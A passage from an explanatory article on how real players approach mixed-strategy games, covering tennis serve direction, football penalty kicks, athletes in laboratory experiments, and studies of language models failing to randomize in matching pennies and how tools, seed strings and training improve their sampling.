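| Sampras to Agassi | 87% | 95% |

Anderson and colleagues found significant gains in all 99 combinations of server, receiver and court surface they examined, including those with women and lower-ranked players. Servers with lower winning rates had the most to gain. They conclude that servers respond fairly well to their beliefs about their chances, but that these beliefs are inaccurate.

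The predictions assume that the receiver keeps playing as before. The best responses are pure strategies, and Djokovic's against Nadal is generally to hit first serves to Nadal's backhand. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that Nadal would soon prepare for this, and they don't advise players to adopt the strategies. They also tried mixtures that a receiver would find harder to detect, and these still raised the chance of winning, but by less.

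Adaptation by receivers limits how long a server could keep the gain, but even a temporary gain is inconsistent with equilibrium. In equilibrium, a server can't expect to do better by changing strategy against the receiver's present behaviour, even for one game. If the gains are real, servers have failed to exploit a weakness in how receivers play.

A more basic doubt is that the gains may be smaller than they look, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high by chance. Suppose that a server wins exactly 65 per cent of points in each of three directions, and a researcher estimates each rate from 100 serves. The highest of the three estimates will average about 69 per cent. Serving only in that direction would then appear to raise the server's chance of winning a game from 83 to 89 per cent, even though all three directions are equally good.

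Anderson and colleagues recognised this problem and tested their strategies on 500 randomly altered versions of each pair's estimates. The gains remained, but the altered versions were centred on the original estimates, so a direction that had looked good only by chance would still have looked good on average. Testing the strategies on matches left out of the estimation would be a better check.

The size of the predicted gains is another reason for caution. If points were independent, Nadal would have to raise his share of points on serve from about 59 to 71 per cent to win the predicted 92 per cent of his service games against Djokovic. One of the best players in history seems unlikely to have been able to gain that much just by aiming differently. The gain for Federer against Djokovic, from about 64 to 68 per cent of points, is more plausible. Anderson and colleagues suggest field experiments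 as the ultimate test.

### Saving the best serve for important points

*Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) tests whether servers play differently when more is at stake. It covers the ten players with the most aces (serves the receiver fails to touch) per match in 2010–2015, and includes only their hard-court matches against similarly ranked right-handed opponents with two-handed backhands. "Pressure" points are those played at 0–30, 15–30 (server's score first), 30–30 or deuce, all tie-break points, and all break points, where the receiver can win the game by winning the point.

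If players treat every point alike, a server's directions should win equally often at both levels of pressure, and the server should choose each direction with the same frequency at both levels. The study rejects this combined prediction at the 1 per cent level for the ten players together, and at the 5 per cent level for six of them individually. When points were not divided by pressure, the joint tests of equal win rates were significant only at the 10 per cent level. Eight of the ten players tended to use their better serves more often under pressure.

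John Isner is the study's main example. On ordinary points from the ad court, he won 72 per cent of points when he served wide and 65 per cent when he served down the middle, yet he served down the middle more often. On pressure points, he served wide more often. The gap of seven percentage points comes from about 420 serves and could easily be chance, so the study's argument depends on the pattern across players.

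In reply, the study suggests that if a receiver gets better at returning a serve after seeing it often, a server may be wise to save the best serve until it matters most. This would contradict the theory that each point is a separate game, but not the broader theory that the players are in equilibrium over the whole match. Testing the broader theory would require knowing how quickly receivers learn.

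Another difficulty is that the results combine different opponents. A stronger receiver forces the server to play more pressure points. If the server also aims differently against stronger receivers, direction and pressure will be correlated in the combined results even if the server never changes the mixture within a match. The study's choice of similar opponents reduces this problem but cannot eliminate it.

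### Penalty kicks

A football penalty reaches the goal too quickly for the goalkeeper to wait and see where it is going, so the kicker and goalkeeper in effect choose simultaneously. Unlike a tennis receiver's guess, the goalkeeper's dive is visible, so researchers can estimate all the payoffs and calculate both players' equilibrium mixtures.

Ignacio Palacios-Huerta did this in 2003 with 1,417 penalties. He reduced the game to two choices by counting kicks down the middle with kicks to the kicker's natural side, the stronger one. The kickers scored at these rates:

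| | Goalkeeper chooses the kicker's weaker side | Goalkeeper chooses the natural side |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to the weaker side | 58.3% | 95.0% |
| Kick to the natural side | 92.9% | 69.9% |

The formulas for a two-by-two game predict that the kicker will choose the weaker side 38.5 per cent of the time and the goalkeeper 42.0 per cent. The observed figures were 40.0 and 42.3 per cent. The match is remarkable, but it is between averages over many players.

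Palacios-Huerta also tested the 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers with at least 30 penalties each. According to Gauriot and colleagues, he rejected equal scoring rates at the 5 per cent level for only two kickers. These individual tests are weak. For a kicker who takes 15 penalties to each side and scores 80 per cent of the time, the gap between the two scoring rates has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points.

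Palacios-Huerta found that the directions of successive kicks were independent, unlike serves in tennis. Spiliopoulos suggests that the long intervals between a player's penalties may help, because a kicker who doesn't have the previous kick in mind can't react to it. Footballers may therefore be no better at randomising than tennis players.

A kicker rarely faces the same goalkeeper many times, so most researchers have to combine kicks against different opponents. This can make equilibrium play look like a mistake. Suppose a kicker takes 50 penalties against each of two goalkeepers. Against the first, the kicker scores 90 per cent of the time on either side and kicks right in 40 of the 50. Against the second, the kicker scores 70 per cent of the time on either side and kicks right in only ten. In the combined record, kicks to the right score 86 per cent of the time and kicks to the left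 74 per cent, even though neither side is better against either goalkeeper.

Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose addressed this problem in 2002 by working out which predictions remain valid when players differ. One prediction, that kickers choose the centre more often than goalkeepers do, held in 459 penalties from the French and Italian leagues. Among 27 kickers with at least five penalties each, they rejected equal scoring rates for five at the 10 per cent level, compared with 2.7 expected by chance. Gauriot and colleagues describe this as weak evidence against equal scoring rates.

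*Heterogeneity in Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* avoids the problem by having the same footballers face each other repeatedly. Most of them behaved consistently with the theory when the study analysed each opponent separately and then combined the test statistics. Significant differences appeared when it treated different opponents as identical. Such differences in ordinary penalty records are therefore weak evidence against equilibrium unless the researcher accounts for differences between opponents. Pooling opponents can also hide real differences, so an average that seems to match the theory perfectly is not strong evidence for equilibrium either.

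### Professional footballers in the laboratory

If footballers have learned to mix well, they might also do so in an unfamiliar game. In 2008, Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported that footballers came very close to equilibrium play in two standard zero-sum games in the laboratory. This would mean students do badly in such experiments because they lack experience of games that reward unpredictability.

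Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley tested the idea with other professionals, including footballers and poker players, but could not reproduce the result. The professionals played much as students had in earlier experiments. This failure alone does not prove that the first result was wrong, because their footballers may have been less skilled than those in the original study or may have responded differently to the experiment.

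Wooders's objection in 2010 was more direct because he compared the same footballers' play in the first and second halves of the original experiment. They had come close to the equilibrium proportions partly by balancing their choices over time, a pattern an observant opponent could have exploited.

Spiliopoulos concludes from the later studies that experience in the field doesn't transfer well to new tasks in the laboratory. An athlete's skill may depend on familiar cues and years of practice against real opponents. If so, we can infer little about how a footballer takes penalties from poor play in a laboratory game, and we have little reason to expect a successful tennis player to play matching pennies well.

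## Language models as players of matching pennies

A language model is a program that writes text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Researchers can have a model play the same round of matching pennies hundreds of times without remembering earlier rounds, which they cannot do with a tennis player or a student. This lets them estimate how likely the model is to choose heads in a single round without having to account for learning.

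To play the equilibrium, a player must work out the right mixture and choose with those probabilities. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word and draws one at random according to those probabilities. But nothing in the training that produces them makes the probability of "heads" equal to the one the game requires.

Early models failed even to simulate a fair coin. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) asked models for one flip at ordinary settings. Llama 3 always answered heads, and GPT-4 did so about nine times in ten. In sequences of 20 flips, the models often alternated between heads and tails even more than people do.

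### Six models and a growing prize

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested the two abilities separately. The first task was Goeree and Holt's game, with these payoffs in units of a base prize:

| | Mismatcher plays heads | Mismatcher plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher plays heads | *k*, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Matcher plays tails | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

The multiplier *k* was 2, 4 or 8, and only the version with *k* = 2 is constant-sum. In equilibrium, the matcher plays heads half the time in all three versions, and the mismatcher plays heads with probability 1/*k*.

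Foster tested three models with public weights (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). None of the six is its maker's strongest model. Each decision was one-off, in a new conversation and for imaginary money. Foster replaced heads and tails with letters such as J and F, and shuffled the letters and the order of the actions to make 12 versions of each prompt. The table shows how often the models chose heads when they reasoned before answering. Each figure comes from 1,440 replies for the models with public weights and 360 for the commercial ones.

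| | Matcher, *k* = 4 | Matcher, *k* = 8 | Mismatcher, *k* = 4 | Mismatcher, *k* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Gemma | 99.8% | 99.7% | 16.2% | 14.7% |
| Qwen | 99.4% | 99.4% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Nemotron | 97.2% | 96.9% | 47.4% | 46.9% |
| Haiku | 98.6% | 95.0% | 19.4% | 16.7% |
| Luna | 97.8% | 97.5% | 33.6% | 23.1% |
| Gemini | 63.9% | 98.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

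With the multiplier at 8, every model chose the side with the larger prize at least 95 per cent of the time as matcher. With the multiplier at 2, the matchers chose whichever action was listed first in 97 to 100 per cent of replies, so an opponent who knew the prompt could have predicted nearly every choice. Every matcher's total was still close to half heads, because exchanging heads and tails leaves the game unchanged at this multiplier, and each prompt that lists heads first is therefore identical to one that lists tails first. The combined total has to be about half whatever the model does, so it is not evidence of mixing.

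Most of the models could work out the equilibrium. Foster read 28 replies from Gemma and Qwen, and in every one the model calculated the mixture correctly and then gave a reason for choosing one action. One reply from Gemma described equilibrium play as flipping a coin, continued, "But since I have to pick one", and chose heads. In a single round against an equilibrium opponent, choosing this way does not lower the model's expected payoff. It becomes a weakness when many copies of a model face the same question and an opponent can learn from their answers.

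As mismatchers with the multiplier *k* at 8, Gemma and Haiku came close to the equilibrium frequency without intending to randomise. In some replies they chose tails because it had the larger equilibrium probability. In others they treated the two actions as tied and chose heads because it gave the players more money in total. An opponent could not tell which reason a model would act on, much as Harsanyi's players cannot see each other's private preferences. But the models were close to equilibrium partly by luck, since both chose heads nearly as rarely when *k* was 4 and the equilibrium probability of heads was twice as high.

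### How the models compare with people

The larger prize seems to attract the models about as strongly as it attracted people in Goeree and Holt's experiment, where 96 per cent of matchers chose heads. But that figure describes 25 people choosing once each, whereas Foster's figures each describe one model choosing repeatedly. In experiments with many rounds, people varied their choices much more, and matchers usually chose the side with the larger prize between half and two-thirds of the time. The comparison with Foster's models is not exact, because those people could learn from their results and the models could not.

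A model's training data may also include accounts of the human experiment. When Gemini played as matcher with a base prize of $100 and a multiplier of 4, summaries of its reasoning mentioned Goeree or Holt in 42 per cent of replies. The other models almost never mentioned them, so imitation of that study probably doesn't explain the general result.

### Carrying out stated odds

Foster's second task had no opponent. The prompt gave a probability for each action, and the model only had to choose between the actions with those probabilities. When the probabilities were unequal and the models reasoned first, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen chose the more probable action every time. Luna chose the less probable action in 6 of 960 replies and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840, though following the given probabilities would have produced it in about 17 per cent of replies. People tend to make the opposite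 error, often matching their choices to the probabilities even when always choosing the more probable option would give a higher payoff.

Reasoning made Qwen worse at this task. Its average error across nine sets of odds was 9 percentage points when it answered immediately and 18 when it reasoned first.

In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) had found the same behaviour in eight earlier models. They asked the models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, and repeated each request 100 times. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with a probability of 45 per cent, it did so in 2 per cent of replies. The rate stayed near zero when the requested probability was below 50 per cent and jumped to nearly 100 per cent when it was above. Setting the temperature to its maximum, which makes less likely words more common, hardly changed this.

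The matching pennies game was zero-sum, with $1.50 at stake when the matcher played heads and $1 when the matcher played tails. In equilibrium, the matcher plays heads with a probability of 40 per cent. The models could calculate the equilibrium mixture but did not follow it when they played.

When Yang and Zhang presented nearly the same game as a start-up's choice between a luxury and an affordable product, the models were less likely to look for a mixed strategy. In one reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned, like Poe's schoolboy, that its rival would expect it to go for the bigger payoff, so it chose the other product.

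### Models that can see their earlier choices

Showing a model its previous choices brings their overall frequencies closer to the stated odds but makes its next choice easier to predict. When Yang and Zhang asked for two answers in one reply, the second tended to compensate for the first. When asked to give "1" 49 per cent of the time, models nearly always gave "0" and then "1".

Foster had the models make ten choices in a row with their earlier choices in view. At even odds, five of the six switched actions between 80 and 99 per cent of the time. The sixth, Nemotron, switched only 41 per cent of the time and still favoured one action. All 48 of Gemma's sequences at even odds contained exactly five of each action, whereas a fair coin would produce about 12 such sequences. When the odds were one in three, Gemma chose the less likely action exactly three times in 44 of its 48 sequences, where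 about 12 would again be expected. An opponent who kept count could predict the later choices, as with cards dealt without replacement.

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026), copies of four older open models played 50 rounds of ordinary matching pennies against each other. The prompt stated that the equilibrium was 50:50. The three larger models came close to even totals by alternating rapidly, while the smallest drifted towards one side.

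At a temperature of zero, a model always picks its most probable word, so it cannot randomize. When two copies of a model played each other, they alternated between the two choices in step. The matcher won all 50 rounds with two of the larger models and 46 with the third, although the mismatcher could have reversed the pattern of wins by repeating a choice once. Even so, both players made each choice exactly as often as the equilibrium prescribes. In 12 randomly generated games with neutral labels and only a mixed equilibrium, none of the four models came near the equilibrium frequencies.

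### Giving the model a source of randomness

Foster also offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. In the task with stated odds, they used it almost every time. Their average errors fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about what chance alone would produce.

In the game, a model also had to decide to use the tool and choose suitable odds. Foster measured the remaining weakness by using half the replies to each prompt to find the opponent's best action and the other half to calculate what that action would earn. The gains in the table are percentages of the opponent's equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all three multipliers.

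| | Used the tool when *k* was 4 or 8 | Matcher plays heads, *k* = 8 | Mismatcher plays heads, *k* = 8 | Opponent's gain without tool | With tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 99% | 55.0% | 10.6% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| Luna | 85% | 58.3% | 15.6% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen | 62% | 73.7% | 8.5% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini | 62% | 78.1% | 0.3% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma | 7% | 99.0% | 9.0% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
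| Nemotron | 94% | 52.8% | 30.6% | 56.2% | 13.7% |

Four of the six models remained exploitable, by about 4 to 14 per cent. The gain from exploiting the other two, Haiku and Luna, was not significantly different from zero. But Luna may be no less exploitable than Qwen. The estimated gains against the two are almost the same, and Luna's is less certain only because Foster collected a quarter as many replies from it.

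Gemma and Nemotron failed for different reasons. Gemma rarely used the tool in the unequal games and kept choosing heads as matcher. A matcher who always plays heads raises the mismatcher's payoff by a third, from 1.5 base prizes to 2, which is the most any matcher can concede. Nemotron used the tool but chose poor odds. As mismatcher it played heads 31 per cent of the time when *k* was 8, which let a matcher who always played heads earn about 68 per cent more than in equilibrium. Gemini always played tails as mismatcher, but this did much less harm because a matcher who anticipated it could gain only 7 per cent.

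Lingyu Yang's *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) also studied the decision to randomise. Two models each had seven horses of different speeds and raced one per round, using each horse once. In equilibrium, a player picks at random from the remaining horses. Before every round, each model received a randomly chosen horse that it could use or ignore.

The weaker models mostly ignored these suggestions. The stronger ones followed them more often when told in the prompt that random play was the equilibrium, especially against other strong models. Against weaker opponents, they tended to exploit predictable play instead, which can be sensible. The effect was clearest when the prompt included the answer, so the experiment is better evidence that strong models can act on this advice than that they can recognise for themselves when to randomise.

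### Larger models and better sampling

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026 in matching pennies. The nearest evidence comes from simpler choices. *Bongard* (2026), a paper about a model built for quick decisions, reports that Qwen3.8 Max answered "heads" to a coin-flip question 40 times out of 40. Qwen3.8 Max is a larger relative of the Qwen model in Foster's study.

Grok 4.7, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick did the same in *Bongard*'s test. *Value Leakage* (2026) examined whether the values of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro influence picks they present as random. In one reply, a model wrote that it needed a random choice to break a tie and then simply named an option.

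Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that models trained as assistants were worse at sampling from probability distributions than their base models, in every model family where the comparison was possible. The gap widened with each stage of this training, although the assistants could still describe the distributions accurately.

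A model without a random-number tool can randomize better by first writing a random string and basing its choice on that. It might add up the numerical codes of the characters and choose heads if the total is even. If each character independently has a 60 per cent chance of an even code, the total for five characters is even 50.02 per cent of the time, because the biases largely cancel. Misaki and Akiba (2025) tested the method on five models in *String Seed of Thought*. For two-way choices with unequal odds, it reduced the gap between the stated odds and the actual choices by 85 to 98 per cent. At even odds it helped four of the five models. It also helped a model play a mixed strategy in rock, paper, scissors against programs that looked for patterns.

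Further training can improve the probabilities themselves. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, had a small model answer each request many times and rewarded the answers that came up too rarely. If *q* is an answer's target probability and *f* is its share of the other answers to the same request, its score is 2(*q* − *f*). For example, if the target is a fair coin and 48 of 64 answers are heads, each heads scores about −0.49 and each tails about +0.52, so training makes tails more likely.

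This training cut the model's probability of heads from 67.8 to 4.1 per cent for a coin that should land heads 0.5 per cent of the time, which is still about eight times the target. It also reduced sampling error by 36 per cent on types of distribution absent from the training. Scores on two general tests were almost unchanged.

In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models on requests for random numbers. The training typically cut the models' sampling errors to between a quarter and a half of their original size, though some models became worse at arithmetic. They argue that such training is most useful for requests like "a random city", where nobody can list all the valid answers for a random-number generator to choose from. Matching pennies has only two moves, so a model that has the right odds can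 use a generator to choose one.
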